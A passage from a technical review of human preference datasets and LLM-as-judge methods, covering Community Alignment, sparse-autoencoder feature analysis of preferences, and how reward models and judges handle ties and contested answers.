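Zhang and colleagues used their sampling method to collect *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Each conversation lasted two to four turns, and annotators chose among four answers at each turn. At the first turn, three answers came from the diversity prompt and one was Llama's default. At later turns, all four came from the diversity prompt. Annotators were told to rely only on their own opinions and to talk to the model about something important to them or connected with their values.

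These comparisons supply the labels that construction can't. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see how opinion splits on a set of answers as well as which answer won. Researchers can also examine each person's choices separately. The median annotator made 67 comparisons over 26 conversations, against 19 over six in PRISM. Annotators also wrote a reason for 44 per cent of comparisons. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

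Picking one answer out of four loses some information because it doesn't show whether the runner-up was nearly as good. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that PRISM's annotators rated every answer from 1 to 100.

The annotators aren't representative of their countries. All of them had to know some English, they were more educated than the general population, and 69 per cent of those in India were men. The team built a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance it by education. The team also left politics, mental health and several other sensitive subjects out of its standard requests, although annotators could raise them in their own conversations.

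Annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour to provide all this, and the team removed more than 350 of them for repeatedly failing quality checks. Constructed pairs avoid this work, but labels for contested values come from annotators' judgments.

### Finding what a dataset can measure

A researcher who has a dataset of comparisons still needs to find out how the answers in it differ and which of those differences people cared about. Movva and colleagues identify both without deciding beforehand what to look for.

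Their method uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It also uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that translates such a list into a set of features, nearly all of them zero for any one input, and then tries to rebuild the original list from them. Since the network can use only a few features at a time, each feature tends to stand for one recognizable property. The method has four steps:

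1. Compute the embedding of each answer in a pair, a list of 1,536 numbers, and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder with 32 features on these differences, allowing about four non-zero features per pair. A positive value means that answer A has more of the property, and a negative value means that answer B does.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature has a large value, and ask it to describe the difference in words. Test the description on 300 other pairs, and drop it if it doesn't match the feature's values.
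4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which answer people chose from each feature, taking the difference in length into account.

The first three steps use no labels and produce a list of measurable preferences, the ways in which the answers differ. The last step uses the labels to find the *expressed preferences*, the differences that correlated with people's choices. A feature can be on the first list but not the second if the answers differ in it but people didn't consistently favour either side.

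Movva and colleagues checked that the features are meaningful. The sparse features achieved about two-thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance. On Community Alignment, 60 per cent of annotators' written reasons matched at least one of the four features active for the pair of answers, compared with 33 per cent for four random inactive features, although the autoencoder had never seen those reasons. The team removed requests with objectively correct answers before the analysis, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct.

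PRISM and Community Alignment illustrate how sampling affects what a dataset can measure, because both gave their annotators the same instruction about discussing their values. On topics such as abortion and religion, PRISM's answers differed mainly in whether the model engaged with the question or declined. Community Alignment's answers differed in what they recommended, such as practical steps or a change of mindset, and in whether they raised social justice or the environment.

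### Preferences in seven datasets

The next table lists one of the strongest preferences in each direction for every dataset. Each figure is the change, in percentage points, in an answer's chance of winning when it had more of the feature than its rival, with length held constant. The LMArena votes come from the website Chatbot Arena.

| Dataset | Marked up | Marked down |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | headings, lists and bold text (+19) | refusing the request (−31) |
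| Community Alignment | concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | prose instead of lists (−48) |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | neutral, clean language (+14) | going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | an informative answer instead of a refusal or brief reply (+44) | answering only "yes" (−32) |
| Reddit | concise, direct advice (+31) | brief replies with no substance (−12) |
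| PKU-SafeRLHF | essay-like, reflective answers (+10) | fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| Tülu 3 mixture | coherent, fluent language (+43) | short, minimal answers (−34) |

LMArena's voters and PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators disagree about refusals. Most of the refusals that LMArena voters marked down most strongly were correct, with one model declining a toxic request and the other writing what the user wanted. Developers often mix such datasets, which could teach a reward model contradictory lessons.

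Human labels can therefore be wrong by a developer's own standards. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on LMArena's votes, and it picked the safe answer 8.9 per cent of the time on a test where guessing would score 25 per cent. They then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, which scored 46.2 per cent with no clear loss on its other tests. They used the feature to find which labels to change, but they had to decide for themselves that the voters were wrong about harmful requests.

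In Community Alignment, answers that promoted traditional, cautious choices and respected authority were 17 points more likely to win. Models rarely write traditional answers unprompted, so annotators comparing ordinary samples might hardly have seen the kind of answer many of them preferred. But this feature combines tradition with caution, and people may have liked only the caution. Answers that left out tradition, history and cultural heritage were also 6 points more likely to win.

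Answers that offered cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical detail were 25 points less likely to win. Annotators' political views affected this preference more clearly than any other preference the team tested, and it also differed by level of education. The choices in Community Alignment therefore vary with who is choosing, which is better evidence of real disagreement than the survey's 41 per cent.

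Movva and colleagues also estimated how much each preference varies from person to person. Formatting was the most divisive feature. Most people disliked prose in place of lists, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred it. Their published figures for spiritual reflections imply, by the same kind of calculation, that about 11 per cent of people would prefer the spiritual answer. A judge trained on everybody's choices would learn to mark spiritual answers down, and would be wrong for that minority.

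The diversity prompt also had a side effect. Answers that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although about 75 per cent of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The printed examples suggest this happened because Llama produced diverse values by inserting them where they weren't relevant. When a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, one answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. Another user wanted help building a website and was advised to choose a host that runs on renewable energy.

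A judge trained on these choices might mark down an answer for raising sustainability even when the user asked about it. This resembles a trace of construction, except that people supplied the labels. When a builder forces answers to differ in a value, they can also differ in relevance, and the judge may learn to penalize the value instead of the irrelevance.

### Inspecting constructed pairs before training

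The first three steps of Movva and colleagues' method need no labels, so a builder could run them on constructed pairs before training a judge. In every pair, the builder would subtract the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen one's, so that a positive value for a feature always means the chosen answer has more of it. If a feature is positive in most pairs, the judge is likely to learn to reward it, whether or not the builder intended that. If no feature captures a quality the judge is meant to assess, the pairs probably vary too little in that quality for the judge to learn it.

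Such a check might have revealed the polite openings in Yang and colleagues' early pairs before they trained a model to say "Thank you" and "Sorry". For the pairs behind Self-Taught Evaluator, it might show whether answers to altered requests tend to be shorter or more formal than answers to the original requests.

The Tülu 3 mixture gives some idea of what the check might find in pairs sampled from models of different strength, since it includes answers from both the model being trained and other models. The most common difference, present in 42 per cent of the pairs, was whether an answer was short and minimal. Most of the other features were about coherence, formatting, following instructions and storytelling. None of the 19 features that passed the team's test concerned religion, tradition or authority. This fits the inference that strong and weak answers seldom differ in values, although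 Tülu's requests may have given the models few chances to express any.

The check would miss some things that matter. A planted wrong date barely changes an answer's embedding, so the flaw the builder introduced may not show up even when its side effects do. The method also uses the answers without the request, so it can't show whether an answer's tone suits the request. Adding the request made little difference to prediction accuracy on average, but it helped more on Anthropic's data. With 32 features, Community Alignment yielded 24 distinct ones, and with 128 it yielded 72, so a quality missing from a short list might appear in a longer one.

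A builder who already knows which quality matters can name it and have a judge compare answers on it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model give reasons for choosing each of two options, grouped the reasons into named dimensions, and had a judge compare the options on each dimension or call the difference negligible. On chatbot answers, their 15 dimensions captured only about 6 per cent of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 14 to 17 per cent for moral dilemmas, films and wines. Named reasons would therefore be a poor substitute for searching the pairs without preconceptions, but they can help check for a particular quality. For requests like "I'm struggling with a loss", a builder could name religious comfort as a dimension and count how often the judge calls the difference between the two answers negligible. If it does so for nearly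 every pair, the builder needs new answers before labels can help.

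## Questions with several good answers: judges that must pick a winner

People with the same values can split evenly between two good answers. The right verdict on such a pair is a tie, but a judge trained on contrast pairs gets no examples of ties, because each pair is built by making one answer worse.

Wang and colleagues left the tied human verdicts out of their MT-Bench test because their models "are trained to give binary decisions". This is common practice. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the 102 tie cases from a newer benchmark because they don't fit its test method. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) mentions "tie" and "unclear" as possible verdicts, then trains its judge to choose between A and B. Tests like these don't measure how a judge handles two equally good answers.

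### Two plans for three days in Rome

Suppose plan A groups Rome's sights by neighbourhood and plan B groups them by period. Both are accurate and fit into three days, and half of travellers would choose each. A *calibrated* judge is one whose stated probabilities match how often people choose each answer. Here, it should give plan A a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, or call a tie.

Suppose a builder uses weak-model sampling and the larger model happened to write plan A, so the label records A as the winner. J1's training would reward a judgment for choosing A. A judgment that correctly finds the plans equally good would receive no reward, because it matches no label. A Bradley–Terry judge would also learn to prefer A. If its only feature is "grouped by neighbourhood", with a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 1, the weight rises to 0.5 after one pass over the pair and 0.88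 after two. The judge then gives plan A a 71 per cent chance of winning and gives the same credit to any later plan grouped by neighbourhood.

Self-Taught Evaluator's filter would also throw away the best evidence of a tie. A judge that could hardly separate the plans might choose A in eight of its 15 judgments and B in seven. The filter would keep only one of the eight, along with its reasons for preferring A. The altered-request method should produce fewer nearly tied pairs than weak-model sampling does, but it still produces some, such as the two nearly identical percentage answers in the paper's example.

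A judge without a tie option can still show uncertainty by changing its verdict when the answers swap places. Wang and colleagues' published scores imply that, on HelpSteer2, swapping the answers changed the seed model's verdict on about 18 per cent of pairs and the trained judge's on about 21 per cent. The trained judge was more accurate but no more consistent. Its accuracy was almost the same in both orders, so it did not strongly favour either position, and the changed verdicts look more like uncertainty than bias.

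### How many people out of ten

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tested whether a reward model's predictions match how people would split between two answers. They used a small model from the Open Assistant project, which was then the most downloaded reward model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They drew 25 pairs from each of six datasets, four of which the model had trained on.

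Three annotators sorted the 150 pairs by whether the request had one correct answer or several, and by whether the two answers were paraphrases of each other. For each pair they also estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The team averaged the three estimates and correlated the averages with the model's predictions. The last column of the table gives the results after the team's remedy.

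| Pairs | Number | Original model | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.802 | 0.799 |
| Several correct answers | 106 | 0.572 | 0.626 |
| One correct answer, unfamiliar datasets | 10 | 0.694 | 0.766 |
| Several correct answers, unfamiliar datasets | 34 | 0.251 | 0.384 |
| Distinct answers | 124 | 0.640 | 0.686 |
| Paraphrases | 26 | 0.631 | 0.652 |

The drop in correlation from 0.802 to 0.572 is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real. The predictions were also further off, by 0.263 on average compared with 0.163, or about 2.6 people in ten compared with 1.6. Part of the drop could still come from the estimates bunching around five out of ten when several answers are correct, which would lower the correlation even if the predictions were no further off.

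The difference on unfamiliar datasets looks larger, but the evidence for it is much weaker. With ten pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.694 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, which overlaps the interval of about −0.1 to 0.5 around 0.251. The published group sizes also contain an error. The paper lists 66 and 40 pairs for the familiar datasets, which supplied only 100 in all. Swapping the 40 with the 34 listed for the last group makes every total correct, so that group probably had 40 pairs.

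In Padmakumar and colleagues' results, the correlation for paraphrased answers was almost the same as for distinct answers, and the average error was smaller, 0.176 against 0.244. These results don't support the paper's claim that paraphrases are another case where reward models do badly. The smaller error makes sense, since a model that scores each text will tend to give similar scores to texts that say the same thing. The hard cases are answers that differ in content and are both good, like the two plans for Rome.

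The human side of the comparison uses three people's guesses about what ten people would prefer, rather than a survey of ten people. The team says that asking for these guesses gives more reliable results than asking annotators for their own preference.

### A margin from ten sampled judgments

The remedy makes training depend on how contested a pair is. For each training pair, the team drew ten judgments from Llama 3 70B Instruct, with enough randomness in the sampling to imitate a group of annotators. If *v* of the *n* judgments favour one of the answers, the margin is

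m = |v − n/2| / (n/2)

A 9–1 vote gives m = |9 − 5|/5 = 0.8, a 6–4 vote gives 0.2 and a 5–5 vote gives 0. The training loss then becomes

−log sigmoid(score of chosen − score of rejected − m)

The model has to separate the answers by a wider gap when the vote is lopsided. If the two plans for Rome start with equal scores, a unanimous vote for either one makes the first update 0.73 times the feature difference, and a 5–5 vote makes it 0.5 times. A contested pair therefore gets a smaller update, but not a zero one, because at m = 0 the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which still drives the two scores apart.

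The remedy raised the correlation from 0.572 to 0.626 where several answers were correct and left it almost unchanged where only one was. The gain varied by dataset, with the correlation rising from 0.472 to 0.658 on PRISM but falling from 0.677 to 0.637 on WebGPT, a question-answering dataset. Each dataset had only 25 pairs, so noise could explain much of this variation.

No person supplied the margins, so the result is evidence, though only modest, against the claim that only people can show which pairs are contested. The winner of each pair still came from existing preference data, and the margin only adjusted how strongly the model learned it. Ten samples from one model also measure how unsure that model is, not how divided people are. If Llama were certain that plan A was better, it would vote 10–0 for it even though half the travellers would choose plan B. Padmakumar and colleagues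 themselves describe the evidence that language models can stand in for varied human preferences as mixed.

Someone training a judge on contrast pairs could use the same idea without extra sampling. Self-Taught Evaluator already samples 15 judgments for each pair. These amount to a vote, and an 8–7 split gives a margin of 0.07. But that margin would come from the judge's own uncertainty, and so originally from its seed model, and the constructed pairs would add nothing to it.

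### Seven colours of the rainbow

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) adds a direct test of questions with several right answers. Its Ties subset has 102 handmade requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

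For example, a model that scores "red" 3.0, "green" 0.5 and "brown" 0.2 ranks them correctly. But it separates red from green by 2.5 and green from brown by only 0.3. An answering model trained on those scores would learn to answer "red" every time.

Models that train only on winners and losers score better on this subset than one might expect. The 8-billion-parameter reward model from Liu and colleagues scored 81.2, and a 70-billion-parameter one from Malik and colleagues scored 88.3. General-purpose judges ranged from 67.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 83.7 for Claude Opus 4.

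The Bradley–Terry update suggests why training without ties can work here. If no pair sets one correct colour against another, training widens the gap between right and wrong answers but never pushes the scores of red and green apart. The lack of variation that keeps a judge from learning about tone is an advantage here. Pairs that differ only in a planted error should keep this advantage, but weak-model pairs may lose it because their answers differ in many ways unrelated to quality.

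The seed model also matters a lot. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models on the same data, one from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and one from the instruction-tuned version. The first scored 54.1 on Ties and the second 76.4. Training data had a less regular effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.4 after training on one collection of pairs, 56.0 after another and 87.6 after both. Given this irregularity, results on 102 requests should be treated with some caution.

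A judge can also give two answers the same score when it could tell which is better. Malik and colleagues found that language models asked to rate answers from 1 to 10 tend to give several candidates the same rating. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) looked at 3,662 pairs of answers that GPT-5 had scored equally, although one was better by the study's reference standard. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly and could return a tie, it picked a side 97.9 per cent of the time and was right on 78.5 per cent of the pairs. Because every pair had a better answer, the result doesn't show whether GPT-5 would call a tie when two answers are equally good.

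### Why annotators split

The rainbow question is easy because its correct answers don't differ in any important way. With real requests, people often disagree about which answer is better because the answers differ in ways that matter to some people. *Diverging Preferences* found that annotators preferred different answers on 39 per cent of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs where every preference was slight.

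The researchers read a sample of these pairs and classified the causes, allowing several per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38 per cent in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting accounted for 20 and 32 per cent respectively, and unclear requests for 20 and 22. Factual errors and other faults contributed to only 14 and 24 per cent. Most of the disagreement therefore reflects differences in what people wanted, and treating the minority's votes as mistakes discards information.

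The paper also measured how often a language-model judge, using a standard prompt that allows ties, named a winner:

| Annotators' verdicts | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |

The judge named a winner less often when most people saw a tie, so it could recognise equal quality to some extent. But on MultiPref, it named a winner as often when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Reward models behaved similarly. One trained on the majority's choices in MultiPref gave the answer it scored higher an average 79 per cent chance of winning where annotators agreed, and 66 per cent where most had called a tie.

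Requiring a judge to pick a winner can penalize a model that asks the user for clarification. The researchers examined the 50 most divisive requests in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language-model judge. In six of the unclear requests, one model asked the user what they meant, and the judge ranked that reply lower in five of those six cases. Someone planning three days in Rome might well prefer to be asked briefly whether they like ruins or churches.

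Training a reward model to predict a spread of opinion helped a little. The model predicted an average and a variance for each answer instead of one score, and it learned from every annotator's label instead of the majority's. The team measured how reliably each model ranked pairs that annotators disagreed on as more divisive than pairs they agreed on; guessing would score 0.5. On MultiPref the new model scored 0.615 and an ordinary reward model 0.458, with the same accuracy at picking the preferred answer. The method needs several human labels for each pair.

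### Judges that report a probability

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to state the probability that people would prefer one answer. Their most successful method was reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (p − y)²

where *p* is the judge's stated probability that a given answer wins, and *y* is 1 if a sampled vote goes to that answer and 0 otherwise. On average, a judge earns the most by stating the true share of votes. The next table applies this reward to plan A, first with a constructed label that always names plan A and then with votes that split evenly.

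| Stated chance that plan A wins | Reward if the label is always A | Average reward if votes split 5–5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The same formula favours 0.5 in one column and complete certainty in the other, so a better reward doesn't help if the label is always the same. Weak-model pairs are a partial exception. If a judge can't tell which of two answers came from the larger model, it scores best over many such pairs by stating 0.5. That would teach it something about uncertainty, but only about which model wrote an answer. If the larger model's plans tend to be longer, the judge could use length to pick a winner confidently, even when travellers split evenly between the two plans.

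Li and colleagues used neither human labels nor constructed pairs. They paired ordinary answers from 11 open models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash voted on them, each time in the role of a randomly drawn persona. Each of the 50,000 training requests had a single vote. After this training, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma judge's predictions were typically about 28 percentage points away from the share of Gemini's votes, compared with 33 points when the untrained model reasoned and then stated a probability. Rescaling the untrained model's raw probabilities by one fitted number reduced the error to 29 points, so training added little on this measure. Training improved accuracy more, as the trained judge agreed with the majority of Gemini's votes on 87 per cent of pairs, against 81 per cent for the rescaled model.

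The team also tested the judges on 1,000 items, each labelled by three human experts. The Gemma judge matched the experts' majority label 73.2 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 matched it 66.5 per cent of the time. But agreement with the majority doesn't show whether a judge's stated probabilities match how people's opinions divide, so the claim that the judges can predict this still depends on Gemini's imitation of people.

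### Judges that abstain

Other methods leave the judge unchanged and decide when to accept its verdict. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the probabilities. If a judge gives plan A a 90 per cent chance of being better when it comes first and 20 per cent when it comes second, the average is 55 per cent. The system will probably withhold a verdict so close to even.

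The cut-off comes from pairs that people have labelled. To keep errors among accepted verdicts to 10 per cent, the method requires at least ten accepted verdicts for every error in the labelled set, plus ten more as a safety allowance. With 20 errors, for example, it needs at least 210 accepted verdicts. In tests with this target, between 9.7 and 9.9 per cent of accepted verdicts were wrong.

The method is only as reliable as the judge's confidence estimates. If the judge gave plan A 90 per cent whichever plan came first, the system would accept the verdict even though travellers split evenly. Badshah and colleagues excluded ties from their tests, so their results don't show whether the judge abstains on them.

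Three related methods also build on an existing judge:

- *TrustJudge* (2025) declares a tie whenever the gap between two answers falls within a tolerance that the user sets.
- *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) returns a shortlist that probably contains the answer people prefer. It names a single winner only when it can certify the choice as reliable, and otherwise abstains or passes the decision on.
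- *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) keeps the judge's weights fixed and brings its distribution of ratings closer to the ratings of several human annotators.

None of the three trains a judge on constructed pairs. A builder could apply the tolerance rule to a judge like J1 without any labels, but would still need some evidence of how people's judgments split to decide how wide the tolerance should be.

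### Ties that a builder can construct

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained on constructed ties in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of synthetic pair to ordinary preference data. In one kind, a language model improves or worsens an answer in a single respect, such as factuality. In the other, Crome attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. For example, two travel plans for Rome would tie as answers to "How do I descale a kettle?" because neither helps with the question.

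With a tie label, the Bradley–Terry target is 0.5 instead of 1, so the update becomes

rate × (0.5 − sigmoid(gap)) × d

Suppose a reward model scores the longer of two off-topic answers 2 points higher, and the pair is labelled a tie. The sigmoid of 2 is 0.88, which is 0.38 above the tie's target of 0.5, so the first update lowers the weight on length by 0.38 times the difference in length. Updates continue until the two scores are equal. An ordinary contrast pair can't do this, because its updates always raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other's.

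The team reports that Crome improves on its baselines by up to 5.4 per cent in average accuracy on RewardBench and up to 13.2 per cent in the Safety category. But every RewardBench pair has a winner, so the benchmark can't show whether the model scores two good answers alike. Crome's ties are between answers that are equally bad. A reward model could learn to give every off-topic answer the same low score and still score the two plans for Rome as far apart as before when the user asks about Rome.

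A builder can also construct ties between good answers if the method guarantees that they are equal. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses pairs with the same substance in which one answer has citation-like formatting, and treats a tie as the correct verdict. It also tests pairs in which one answer is moderately better, and counts ties there as a loss of the judge's ability to detect real differences. Training on constructed ties would need the same check, since a judge can match every tie label by calling every pair a tie.

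Paraphrases, formatting changes and lists of colours are equal by construction, but the two plans for Rome differ in substance, and each is better for some travellers. To label them a tie, a builder has to know that about as many people would choose one as the other, which requires either people's choices or a model's estimate of them.
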